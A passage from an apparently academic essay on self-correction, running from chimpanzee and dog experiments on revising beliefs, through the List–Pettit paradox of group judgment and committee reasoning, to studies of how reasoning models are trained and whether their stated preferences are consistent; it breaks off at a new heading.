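|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | food seen through blurry glass | a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it | a fully transparent screen |
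| Sound | a rattle from the box | a stone | a leaf |

The chimps were significantly more likely to switch boxes after the picture or the stone than after the controls (χ² = 16.27, *p* < .001). The effect did not differ significantly between visual and auditory clues (χ² = 0.11, *p* = .743). Engelmann told 404 Media that no one had really believed the chimps would do it.

These statistics show that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but not how large it is. News reports give rough success rates for the experiments as a whole. Briefly's *The evolution of rationality* says the chimps followed the evidence in about 80 per cent of cases. IFLScience's *Chimps can revise beliefs when confronted with conflicting evidence* says they made the rational choice two to three times as often as the other, which would be 67 to 75 per cent of the time. Neither figure separates the chimps that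 saw a stone from those that saw a leaf. Even so, the chimps chose wrongly fairly often, as people did in the lottery experiments.

### Learning from repeated failures

Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, like the idea of testing animals with undermining defeaters, but think the studies Melis and Monsó cite can't provide such a test. One of these studies, published by Akiko Takaoka and colleagues in 2015, tested dogs. In the first phase, a person pointed to whichever of two containers held food. In the second, the same person sometimes pointed to the empty one. In the third, the person was reliable again, but the dogs tended not to follow. When a different person pointed in the third phase, the dogs followed again.

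Melis and Monsó suggest that the dogs had judged the first person unreliable. Niederl and Virányi point out that the dogs had learned about the person by going to the container and finding nothing, and each empty container was an overriding defeater. A few of these could have weakened the dogs' association between that person's pointing and food, without the dogs assessing the pointing as evidence. The second person had no such history, so both explanations predict what the dogs did.

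They call this the Acquisition Problem. Whenever an animal learns that a source is unreliable through its own repeated failures with that source, a learned association explains its behaviour equally well. Niederl and Virányi accept that we shouldn't prefer either a simple or a sophisticated explanation unless the evidence favours it, and here the evidence favours neither.

Their objection works less well against a study in which chimps looked at two grapes through lenses that made the larger one look smaller. The chimps learned to pick the smaller-looking grape. Melis and Monsó think a learned rule is an unlikely explanation, because chimps usually need hundreds of trials to learn to choose the smaller of two things to get the larger. Niederl and Virányi reply that the chimps needed only to learn to avoid the larger-looking grape when it was in its box. But this rule is very close to the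 one chimps find difficult, so Niederl and Virányi would have to explain why it is much easier to learn.

One way around the problem is to change the clue but keep the source. In 1988, Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth repeatedly played vervet monkeys a recording of one monkey's call announcing another group when no other group was nearby. The listeners soon stopped paying much attention to it. They were also fairly quick to dismiss a different call with a similar meaning from the same monkey. That looks more like distrust of the caller, though Melis and Monsó admit that the monkeys paid less attention to the new call rather than ignoring it from the start. The listeners could also have come to associate the caller's voice with nothing happening.

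Blakey and colleagues gave a stricter test to 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. One person always indicated the screen with a reward behind it, and another was right only half the time. Each used three actions in turn, such as crouching by the screen or making a sound there. A subject that had judged the second person unreliable should have been wary as soon as that person used a new action. But all three groups followed the unreliable person as willingly as the reliable one. They did follow less in later trials, perhaps because they had become less certain in general. In a follow-up, *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, adults did treat the two kinds of informant differently. The test gave dogs a good opportunity to show that they judge how reliable people are, so their failure makes the simpler explanation of Takaoka's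 result more likely.

### What the stone tells a chimp

In a footnote, Niederl and Virányi say that much the same complaint arguably applies to the 2025 chimp experiments. They think the new evidence in those experiments overrides the chimps' earlier evidence, making the earlier evidence irrelevant rather than merely doubtful.

The original complaint doesn't apply to the fifth experiment, because the chimp saw the stone before making its final choice and so could find out that the rattle was a bad clue without following it to an empty box. Whether the stone is an overriding defeater depends on whether finding it is evidence that the box holds no food.

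Suppose the food is equally likely to be in either box. If it is in the left-hand box, that box will certainly rattle. Each box also has a 1 in 5 chance of containing a stone, which would make it rattle with or without food. There are crumbs by the right-hand box, which are twice as likely if the food is there. The odds that the food is on the left are then:

- after the rattle and the crumbs: (1 / 0.2) × (1 / 2) = 2.5 to 1
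- after the stone comes out: (0.2 / 0.2) × (1 / 2) = 0.5 to 1

The chimp should start with the left-hand box and then switch. The stone removes the support that the rattle gave for food on the left, which leaves the crumbs as the deciding evidence. It isn't evidence against food on the left, because it was equally likely to be there with or without food. A fact that weakens existing evidence like this is an undermining defeater by Niederl and Virányi's own definitions, even if it makes that evidence completely irrelevant.

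They would have a better case if the chimps assumed that each box holds only one thing. A stone in the box would then mean no apple, which is an overriding defeater. But a leaf would also mean no apple, and the chimps were less likely to switch after seeing the leaf. The difference makes sense if the chimps understood that a stone could have made the noise and a leaf couldn't. Chimps eat leaves, so a sceptic could say that the leaf put them off less than the stone did. A control with something light and inedible, such as a scrap of cloth, would help to rule this out.

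The footnote applies more easily to the picture of the apple. If the chimp could no longer see anything like an apple behind the glass once the experimenter had revealed the picture, it might have switched because the food seemed to be gone. In both versions, the chimps might also have learned during the experiment. A chimp that found food in the other box after seeing a stone might have learned to switch whenever a stone appeared. Its first trial with a stone is therefore the most informative, for the reason Melis and Monsó gave.

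### The tunnel experiment

Niederl and Virányi propose an experiment that would avoid learned associations. An animal can fetch food through either of two tunnels, which are identical except that one is opaque. The opaque tunnel is better only when a competitor is watching, because it hides the animal. The animal would learn about the food, the tunnels and the competitor in three separate phases, and would first meet all three together in the test. If it chose the opaque tunnel on its first attempt, it couldn't have learned from experience how to combine the three.

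Niederl and Virányi call the competitor's presence a "higher-order reason" because it changes how strongly another fact, the opacity of the tunnel, counts in favour of an action. They think that responding to higher-order reasons is what matters, and that responding to undermining defeaters is just one example of this.

The design deals well with learned associations, but success wouldn't show self-correction, since the animal needn't find anything wrong with its evidence or its thinking. It could just believe that the competitor can't see into the opaque tunnel and want to keep its food. Chimps did something similar in a 2015 study that Melis and Monsó describe, where they preferred to steal food from under a lid they had experienced as opaque over an identical-looking one they had experienced as see-through. The definition of a higher-order reason may also include too much. The fact that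 a lever brings a certain food is a reason for a rat to press it only if the rat wants that food. When the rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment came to dislike the food, they pressed less, but nobody would conclude from this that they had reflected on their reasons.

Their other suggestion is closer to the passport case. An animal could watch a second animal follow a person's pointing and find nothing, before meeting that person itself. This would be better evidence than the dog experiment because the observer would have had no failures of its own, though animals might also form associations by watching.

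### Apes and children who look again

The apes that took a second look had a different problem, because two good clues conflicted and nothing showed which was wrong. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022) gave this problem to 18 great apes, 64 three-year-olds and 66 five-year-olds. Each participant looked through windows into two boxes and chose the one with the bigger reward. The experimenter then turned the boxes to show a second window in each. In some trials, a magnifying or minimising lens made the other reward look bigger. Participants could look into the boxes from above before making a final choice.

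Overall, the apes and children looked more often when the two views conflicted (χ² = 16.095, *p* < .0001). The apes and the five-year-olds seem to account for this, because the three-year-olds looked slightly more often when the views agreed.

In a second study, with 17 apes, 72 three-year-olds and 42 five-year-olds, the conflicting evidence came from a partner's choice. The participant and the partner both watched the experimenter put a reward in one box. The experimenter, who had already put an identical reward in the other box, then secretly hid the first one using a hole in the floor of its box. The partner looked inside, saw the reward in the other box and chose it. This time children of both ages checked more often, but the apes mostly didn't.

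The opposite patterns in apes and young children come from comparing the two studies. Within each study, the differences between the groups were not significant. When O'Madagain and colleagues combined the data, the apes responded more to conflicting views than to a conflicting partner (*p* = .037), and the three-year-olds did the reverse (*p* < .001). The result for the apes is therefore much less secure. The apes also had less confidence in their partners to begin with. In a later test, where only the partner had seen the reward, the apes followed the partner's choice 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for the children.

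Blakey and colleagues classify the conflicting views as overriding defeaters, because the second view is direct evidence against the first belief. So the apes didn't have to judge either view unreliable, and their second look may still have been an automatic response to being unsure.

O'Madagain and colleagues reply that an automatic search would have been random, but the apes looked exactly where the answer was. This isn't very persuasive, because all the participants had shown in warm-up trials that they would look into the boxes when they couldn't see the rewards. A better piece of evidence is that, when the views conflicted, participants were more likely to look first into the box that the new view had counted against (*z* = 7.93, *p* < .0001). If they had been thinking only about the new view, it shouldn't have mattered whether the old one agreed, so their earlier belief must still have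 influenced them. However, this result combines all the participants, so it doesn't show whether the same was true of the apes alone.

### Monkeys that decline a test

Researchers had the same dispute about monkeys that seem to know when they don't know. In 1997, J. David Smith and colleagues trained two rhesus monkeys to judge whether a box on a screen contained exactly 2,950 dots or fewer than that. A third response let the monkeys skip to an easy trial. They used it mostly when the number was too close to 2,950 to judge easily.

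In 2001, Robert Hampton tested memory in two other rhesus monkeys. They saw a picture, waited, and in two-thirds of trials could choose whether to take a test on it. Picking the right picture earned a peanut, and declining the test earned a less tasty pellet. Both monkeys were more accurate when they had chosen to take the test than when they had to take it. They also declined more often when they had been shown no picture.

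Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that the monkeys needn't have been monitoring their own minds. They could have beliefs of different strengths and choose the option with the best expected result. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to a monkey, a wrong answer is worth −1 and declining is worth 0.3. If the monkey is 90 per cent sure that the box is full, answering is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it should answer. If it is 55 per cent sure, answering is worth only 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, so it should decline. The monkey has to be unsure about the dots to do this, but it doesn't have to think about being unsure. Carruthers and Brendan Ritchie later added that an animal might learn to use its own hesitation as a cue.

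The same reasoning applies to Jones and Call (2024), *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*. After a chimp chose one of two cups, the researchers offered it a smaller but certain reward instead. Chimps accepted more often if they hadn't been able to see where the food went. They may have recognised that they could be wrong, as the title suggests, but a weak belief about where the food was would also have made the certain reward more attractive.

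### What the chimp thinks about

Carruthers's explanation can also account for the stone trials, if we assume the chimp knows something about what causes noises. When it sees the stone, a chimp that knows that stones rattle and leaves don't could become less sure that the box contains food. The calculation of its odds involved only food, stones, crumbs and noises. It did not represent the chimp's own belief, or the rattle as evidence for that belief.

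Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that the chimps explicitly represented and weighed their evidence. Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that responding in this way means being aware of why one holds a belief. O'Madagain, commenting for Live Science, also thought the fifth experiment showed something the first two didn't, because the chimps had to keep track of their original evidence to see that the new information affected it. The chimps do seem to have needed to remember that evidence, since the stone could make no difference to a chimp that had forgotten the rattle or never connected it with the food. But a chimp could keep track of a clue without judging it. It might think "that noise was a bad reason to choose this box", or only "the stone made that noise".

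A critic raised the same problem about the woman with the passport, suggesting that she need only have thought about the passport and not about her two claims. We can ask her what she was thinking, but we can't ask the chimps. Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal minds at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American (*Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*) that he believes the chimps were reflecting but is agnostic about what their reflection contains, and that they may think mostly in pictures.

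In his 2026 review of Pettit, O'Madagain argues that the results with three-year-olds support Pettit's account of how people came to check their evidence. But he thinks the ape results from both sets of experiments suggest that disagreement may be only one of several routes to this ability.

The conference abstract describes a newer experiment in which 22 chimps took account of what others knew. A chimp chose a box, and a competitor then chose the other one. Chimps changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did (*z* = 2.02, *p* = .043). This is consistent with the earlier finding that apes ignored a partner's disagreement, because the apes in that study had evidence of their own. The newer result suggests that an animal can, without words, take another's choice as a sign of where the food is and consider how well informed that choice was.

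Pettit can accept all these results if the chimps were only working out what had made the noise. He already allows that animals update their beliefs through processes inside them, and he could treat the stone as a harder case of this. But if the chimps judged the rattle to be a bad reason, they did much of what he thinks language made possible, and they did it without language. The experiments show that chimps revise their choices when the quality of their evidence changes, but they don't yet show which of the two the chimps were doing.

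## A committee that contradicts itself

A chimpanzee's reasoning is hidden from the people who test it, but a committee does much of its reasoning aloud and keeps minutes. The minutes record what the committee had already decided, whether a member noticed a conflict, and what the members did about it. A committee can also become consistent either by following a rule that prevents conflicts or by finding and resolving them, so the same group can show what each method achieves.

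### Three workers and a safety guard

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it if, and only if, three claims are true: the danger is serious (*p*), the guard would work (*q*), and they can bear the loss of pay (*r*). Call the workers Ann, Bob and Carol. After discussing the matter, they hold these views:

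| | *p*: serious danger | *q*: effective guard | *r*: bearable loss | *p* and *q* and *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bob | no | yes | yes | no |
| Carol | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each worker is consistent. Ann, for example, thinks the danger is serious and the loss bearable but doubts that the guard would work, so she opposes buying it. But if the group adopts the majority's view on each claim, it accepts *p*, *q* and *r* but rejects "*p* and *q* and *r*". The group decides not to buy the guard even though it accepts everything it agreed would justify buying it.

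The conflict arises because each majority is a different pair of workers. Legal scholars had already noticed the problem in courts. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. If two of three judges find that there was a contract, and two find that he did what it would have prohibited, there may be only one judge who finds both. The defendant then wins if the judges vote on his liability and loses if they vote on the two issues separately.

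### What List and Pettit proved

It's natural to look for a better procedure than majority voting. List and Pettit proved that none can guarantee a rational set of group judgments while meeting three modest conditions. They count a set of judgments as rational if it is complete, consistent and deductively closed. This means that for every claim on the agenda, the set includes the claim or its negation but never both, and that it includes every claim on the agenda that follows from the others in the set. They assume that each member's own judgments are rational in this sense. The conditions on the procedure are:

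- **Universal domain.** The procedure must work for every possible combination of rational members, however much they disagree.
- **Anonymity.** It must not matter who holds which views. If Ann and Carol swapped ballots, the result would be the same.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a claim must depend only on the members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim. If two votes out of three are enough to accept *p*, they are enough to accept anything else.

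The theorem applies to any group of two or more people whose agenda includes two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they aren't both true. To prove it for three people, suppose Ann accepts both *p* and *q*, Bob accepts only *p*, and Carol accepts only *q*. Then *p*, *q*, and "*p* and *q* aren't both true" each have two supporters. By anonymity and systematicity, the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "*p* and *q*", which implies *p*, a claim it doesn't accept. The argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so requiring two-thirds or unanimity wouldn't help.

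Groups can be rational despite the theorem. Often their members' views cause no conflict, and a group can guarantee consistency if it gives something up. It could let one member decide everything, which violates anonymity, or rely on its members not disagreeing in certain ways. List showed that majority voting gives consistent results if an odd number of members can line up so that, on every claim, all the supporters are to one side of all the opponents. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent.

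A group could also give up completeness and adopt a judgment only if it has very wide support. If the group votes on *k* claims, its judgments will be consistent if each needs the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members then disagree with any one judgment, so at least one member agrees with them all, and her views are consistent. The three workers vote on four claims, so they would need more than three-quarters, which means all three. They would decide against the guard and have no view about the danger, the guard's effectiveness or the loss of pay. List and Pettit think a group that needed this much agreement could rarely get anything done.

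### Letting earlier judgments settle later ones

Most groups would do better to give up systematicity and let some judgments determine others. Under the sequential priority rule, a group takes its questions one at a time and votes only if its earlier judgments leave the answer open. Otherwise it accepts whatever follows from them. If the workers vote on *p*, *q* and *r* first, they accept all three and are committed to buying the guard, though each of them thinks they shouldn't.

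With the same people and the same views, a different order gives a different result.

| Order of questions | What the group concludes without a vote | Does it buy the guard? |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, *q*, *r*, then all three together | all three claims are true | yes |
| all three together, *p*, *q*, then *r* | the loss isn't bearable | no |
| all three together, *p*, *r*, then *q* | the guard isn't effective | no |
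| all three together, *q*, *r*, then *p* | the danger isn't serious | no |

Whichever question comes last, the group gives it the answer that most members reject. A chair who wants the guard can get it by leaving the question of buying it until last. As List and Pettit acknowledge, there is also no general way to say which questions should come first, because one person's premise may be another's conclusion.

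The rule guarantees consistency without anyone having to monitor the group for conflicts. A clerk who knew nothing about electricity could run the meeting with a list of past decisions and a program that works out what follows from them. The group would be rational by design, like the table-top robot.

But the rule makes the group insensitive to evidence. If *r* comes last, the group concludes that the workers can't bear the loss, even if two of them have just checked their bank statements and found that they can. The group also can't revise its earlier judgments. Suppose it accepts in January that the danger is serious, and in June an inspector finds that the wiring is safe. The January judgment stands, and the group keeps drawing conclusions from it. *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend 2013) quotes Pettit's point that when our beliefs imply something new, it may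 be rational to give up one of them instead of accepting the implication. If the woman with the passport had followed the sequential rule, she would have kept her belief about the drawer because she formed it first.

### Voting, checking and revising

Pettit therefore prefers a procedure that uses straw votes, which are votes that don't bind the group.

1. The members vote on a new question and treat the result as provisional.
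2. They check it against the judgments already on record.
3. If there is a conflict, they identify the judgments that can't all stand.
4. They consider every way of removing the conflict, including changing an old judgment, and decide which to adopt.

Suppose the workers have accepted *p*, *q* and *r*, and then vote against buying the guard. They can remove the conflict by giving up any one of the three claims or by buying the guard after all. They recheck the evidence and find that the manufacturer tested the guard on a different machine, so they give up *q*. They could have done this whether they voted on *q* first or last. This procedure escapes the theorem because it also violates systematicity. The group's final view of *q* depends on its other judgments as well as on how many people voted for *q*.

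The procedure can still fail to produce a decision. If each worker votes to give up the claim they rejected from the start, Ann votes against *q*, Bob against *p* and Carol against *r*, and they tie three ways. To break the tie, at least one of them has to ask which of the group's judgments has the weakest support, even if it isn't the one they rejected.

Pettit thinks a group that uses straw votes is reasoning, because its members ask how several propositions bear on one another in order to get the group's judgments right, and the group changes a judgment in response to the answer. The woman with the passport did the same when she compared her two beliefs. Under the sequential rule, the group's judgments are consistent without anyone asking how the propositions bear on one another.

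### A group that sees the problem and does nothing

A group that reasons can also fail to act on its conclusion. Pettit's example is the editorial committee of an academic journal, whose three members decide everything by majority vote. During one year, they promise subscribers that the price won't go up for five years, agree to let outside reviewers decide which papers to publish, and then vote to treat technical papers, which cost more to produce, on equal terms with the rest.

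These policies may be impossible to carry out together. Suppose subscriptions bring in £60,000 a year and the journal publishes 80 papers, which cost £500 each to produce, or £1,500 if they are technical. If the reviewers choose 40 technical papers, the bill is

(40 × £500) + (40 × £1,500) = £80,000

and the committee has promised not to raise the price.

Each editor may have a consistent view. The first would drop outside review, the second would drop the price promise, and only the third would stop treating technical papers equally. The committee finds the conflict in its minutes. The editors agree that subscribers are relying on the promise and reviewers have already started work, so the policy on technical papers has to change. But in the final vote, the first two editors, who are both keen on technical work, vote for equal treatment again, so the committee doesn't make the correction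 it decided on.

Pettit compares this to weakness of will, as when someone concludes that she ought to get up but stays on the sofa. The committee can be weak-willed even though neither of the two editors is, since each votes for a policy that fits his or her own views about the journal.

The sequential rule would have prevented this. Once the committee had accepted the price promise and outside review, it would have rejected equal treatment without a vote, and the two editors could not have interfered. So straw votes let a group respond to evidence, but only if its members are willing to carry out what it decides.

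### Who does the correcting?

A sceptic may say that the group hasn't corrected anything, because it is Carol who reads the minutes, sees the conflict and persuades the other two. If people do all the reasoning, the sceptic may see no need to suppose that the group reasons as well.

Pettit's supporters can point out that Ann, Bob and Carol were each consistent throughout, so the inconsistent judgments must have been the group's. Townsend shows that the members' consistency isn't enough to establish this. Suppose a television station asks three viewers whether it should drop *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men* to make room for Olympic diving. Two of them want the diving, a different two want to keep *Game of Thrones*, and another two want to keep *Mad Men*. The majority views conflict, but the viewers have only disagreed with each other, and no group has contradicted itself.

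The workers differ from the viewers because they have to act together on the result, and they can't both buy the guard and not buy it. Townsend adds that if the viewers pooled their money and bought the station, the conflict would become their problem too.

Even so, having to act together doesn't create a new agent. A couple who have to agree on a shopping list are still just two agents. The case for a group agent is stronger when the group's judgments keep guiding its actions even though its members disagree with them. When the company votes on the three claims first, it buys a guard that all its owners would rather not buy, and someone who asked each owner only about the guard would predict the wrong decision. But someone who knew the owners' votes on the claims and the rule for combining them would predict the decision correctly, without attributing any beliefs to the company.

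Straw votes make that kind of prediction harder because the result depends on a discussion as well as a fixed rule. Pettit could add that the woman with the passport also reasons by means of her parts. But no part of her brain knows what a passport is, whereas Carol understands the group's problem. It seems fair to say that the fault was in the group's judgments and that Carol noticed it. Whether the group noticed it too depends on whether her noticing, as part of a procedure they all accept, counts as the group's own.

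### Who sets up the procedure?

Townsend raises a different difficulty about how such a group could begin. Pettit says group agents are "made, not born". If the group makes itself into an agent by adopting a procedure for reasoning, it seems it must already be an agent to adopt one.

Pettit replies that individuals can do this together through a joint intention. Each person intends that they achieve some purpose together and intends to do her part. She has these intentions because she believes the others have them too, and all of them are aware of this. Three friends can carry a piano upstairs this way without forming a group agent. Similarly, Ann, Bob and Carol could adopt a procedure before there is any group that reasons.

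Townsend accepts that a joint intention could explain why the members want their group to be consistent. He doesn't think they can jointly intend to make the group reason, because they would have to become "subpersonal machinery" inside a larger agent. He compares this to intending to find out by accident that your partner is having an affair. You might hope for such an accident, but you can't intend to play a part in it.

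The comparison is not very convincing. A union delegate who votes as her branch instructed is carrying out someone else's decision, perhaps one she argued against. She still votes intentionally, and she could have intended beforehand to vote as instructed. Committee members can commit to a procedure in the same way, knowing that it may require them to support a decision they dislike.

Townsend also mentions O'Madagain's objection that a group has to decide the order in which it takes its questions. That decision may depend on further questions, which also need an order, and so on. A group can avoid this regress because it doesn't have to choose all its procedures by reasoning as a group. The law tells a court how to reach a verdict, and a company's founders write its rules. Children don't reason their way into being able to reason either, because other people teach them. Townsend also looks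 outside the group when he tentatively suggests that a group becomes an agent partly because other people recognise it as one.

### Reasoning together instead of voting

Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, agrees that groups can be agents but thinks it is a mistake to start from voting. People who vote the same way often have different reasons, so a group that only counts votes may have no reasons of its own. When her philosophy department at Columbia reviewed its PhD requirements, some colleagues wanted students to learn two foreign languages, some wanted a serious course in logic, and she wanted no requirement except the dissertation. If they had settled it by voting, the director of graduate studies could have told students only that a majority had voted for the rules, for various reasons.

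Rovane thinks the members should instead pool everything that any of them considers relevant and work out together what it supports. Her model is the Manhattan Project, whose director, Robert Oppenheimer, told his scientists to work out at joint meetings what all their findings meant together, rather than arrive with their conclusions fixed. For Rovane, a group is an agent when its members are committed to reaching judgments in this way, from the group's own point of view, which no single member needs to share.

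Discussing the reasons for decisions can reveal faults that a straw vote would miss. Suppose the department decides that there is no point in requiring a foreign language unless students learn it very well, and then requires only a basic course in logic. The two decisions are compatible. But if a little knowledge of a language is useless, the department needs to explain why a little knowledge of logic isn't. The conflict is between its reasons, so the members will find it only if they discuss them.

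Rovane acknowledges that this isn't a realistic way for very large groups to make decisions. She also concludes that when she helps the department deliberate, that part of her thinking belongs to the department and not to her. List and Pettit hold that a human being remains a single agent whatever groups she joins, but Rovane thinks a person's unity, like a group's, has to be achieved "through effort and will". For example, a girl who lives in a very traditional immigrant home and attends an elite high school might reason from one point of view at home and another at school.

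It is less clear that Rovane herself divides in this way at a department meeting. She says she is willing to set her own opinion aside because she thinks it better for the department to exist, and to decide by reasoning together, than to have anyone dictate to it. These reasons are her own, and they cover what she does both in the meeting and outside it.

Rovane confines her argument to reflective agents, and she says that human beings start life without deliberating at all. Her account therefore covers one special kind of agent, which is what the modest claim requires. The strong claim would be much more plausible if all agents had to create their own unity by deliberating.

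### A ship and a termite colony

A group can also behave in an organised way without anyone deliberating about what it should do. Termites build elaborate structures and store food for the winter, but no termite has a plan for the colony. Each responds to its immediate surroundings, and the colony's behaviour results from these responses. Ismael (2010), in *Self-Organization and Self-Governance*, calls systems like this self-organising and contrasts them with self-governing ones, such as a ship with its crew and instruments.

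Most of the crew do small jobs, such as reading an instrument or passing on a number, and know little about the rest of the ship. Even the officers needn't have the whole plan in their heads. But all the readings go onto a map, where the officers can see the ship's position, compare it with the destination and decide on a course. The crew then adjust the sails and rudder, the ship moves, and new readings come in. For Ismael, the ship governs itself because it gathers scattered information in one place, combines it with stored information, and steers by the result.

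This makes the ship more flexible than the colony. Termites in the same conditions behave much the same way each time, and when such a system adapts, it usually does so slowly. The ship can turn left at a lighthouse on the way out and right at the same lighthouse on the way home, because its response depends on where it is going.

A committee that votes on each question separately and keeps no minutes is rather like the termites, since its overall position is just whatever the separate votes add up to. The minutes give it something like a map. But both the sequential rule and the straw-vote procedure use minutes, so a group can govern itself in Ismael's sense without correcting itself. A GPS-guided missile, another of her examples, can compare its position with its target and change course without checking whether two entries on its map conflict. The journal committee did check whether its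 policies conflicted, though it then failed to act on the answer.

A group also doesn't need a map to be consistent. An ant colony choosing a nest can be more consistent than a single ant, even though no ant checks the colony's decision.

Ismael points out that a self-governing system also gives outsiders somewhere to intervene. If lawmakers want a chain of shops to stop selling bullets, they can order head office to end the sales instead of going to every branch. A subscriber who notices that the journal's promises conflict can write to the editors and ask which they mean to keep. But a farmer who wants termites to build somewhere else has nobody to persuade, and can only change the conditions each termite meets.

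## A language model that checks its own answers

If someone tells a language model that it has contradicted itself, it will usually apologise and offer a new answer. Some models also write "wait, that can't be right" in the middle of a problem, before anyone has objected. Malcolm's dog plausibly has beliefs but can't say that it has found a mistake in one, whereas philosophers disagree about whether a language model has any attitudes to correct. The model's words don't settle whether it has them, because Block's lookup table could apologise too.

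### How a model learns to check

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each word, or part of a word, that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model first learns these probabilities from a huge amount of human writing, which includes many examples of people correcting themselves. Developers of "reasoning models" add another stage of training, in which the model writes many attempts at a maths problem. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, so nobody has to mark the steps in between, and the training then makes the kind of text that led to right answers more likely.

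This training rewards checking only if checking works. Suppose a model's first answer is right 60 per cent of the time. If going back over the problem repairs half of the wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of the right ones, the model's accuracy becomes

(0.6 × 0.95) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.77

and training will make it check more often. If checking repairs only 5 per cent of the wrong answers and spoils 10 per cent of the right ones, accuracy falls to 56 per cent. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model trained in this way, with no worked examples to copy, had begun to stop and re-examine its approach. Its success rate on a US maths competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent during training, though checking was only one of the things that changed.

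### Do a model's choices fit together?

If a model's answers had no consistent pattern, it would make little sense to treat them as attitudes, let alone to ask whether the model corrects them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the consistency of 23 models using 500 possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed a model two events, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the events in both orders.

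They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the choices. Each event *x* has an average utility μ<sub>x</sub> and a variance σ<sub>x</sub>², which allows for wavering. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a kayak has an average utility of 1, a parrot has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak about 84 per cent of the time.

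The larger the model, the better such utilities fitted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three events formed a cycle. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce cycles in 25 per cent of the sets, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models also named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

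In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting.

### Adding an answer and improving an option

Both studies forced the models to choose, which may have created some of the preferences they found. Mazeika and colleagues reported, for instance, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked the same model to compare lives in 11 countries. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but it chose "no preference" for every pair when a five-point scale offered that option.

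GPT-4o's neutral answers don't prove that it is impartial. A manager who always hires his friends' children might also tick "no preference" on a form. But we know about his favouritism from the people he hires, whereas GPT-4o's forced choices are only answers to another questionnaire.

The order of the options also matters. Some models tend to answer "A" whichever event is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question has no option for it, because the utilities fit better once they average the two orders. That is reasonable, but averaging would turn a fixed habit of answering "A" into an even split whatever caused the habit.

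Some inconsistency remains even when the wording and order stay the same. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven openly available models compare every pair of 50 items on each of four subjects, including whom a runaway car should kill. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to kill a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly favoured killing the old woman over the athlete.

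Their test is stricter than counting cycles. If a model's choices come from one ranking plus random error, and it picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. With wording and order fixed, every model significantly violated this rule on every subject. A model that picked A over C 75 per cent of the time would break the rule without having cyclic preferences, so this result is compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika's team found.

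Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may behave as if it contained several consistent rankings and used one of them for each reply. They call this a "parliament of thoughts". Each of the three workers who voted on the safety guard was likewise consistent, and only their combined judgments conflicted. For the runaway car, the best fit used the equivalent of about one ranking for Gemma 4 31B and nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

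But the best fit for another model, OLMo 3 7B, also used nearly five rankings when the model compared the populations of American cities. OLMo is unlikely to hold five conflicting opinions about which cities are bigger, so several rankings can evidently fit a model's answers without being sets of values. Chawla and colleagues make no claim about the mechanism inside the model.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model that prefers one option to another still prefers it when that option gets better. Someone who would rather save ten people than receive a kayak should also prefer saving a hundred people to receiving the kayak. They prepared 100 series of seven statements, with each statement more desirable than the last, and compared every statement with 30 fixed alternatives. As the statements in a series become more desirable, a consistent model should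 never choose them less often over the same alternative.

On average, the models passed this test for 59.5 per cent of the combinations of series and alternative. The scores ranged from 10.1 per cent, for a version of GLM-4.5 without the later stages of training, to 80.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. Each comparison used only 20 choices, so a single stray choice could break the order. But the models could recognise the order when asked directly. Opus 4.6 picked the better of two statements from the same series 98.2 per cent of the time.

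Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.4 Nano's score from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent, which suggests that written reasoning can make choices more consistent. But it lowered the score of the fully trained GLM-4.5 from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

Models can also be inconsistent about what other people want. If a model estimates that a man would pay £30 for a kettle and £20 for a toaster, it should also estimate that he would want £10 to swap the kettle for the toaster. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise such judgments. If these judgments are attitudes, they are conflicting beliefs about the man.

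### Preferences that don't motivate

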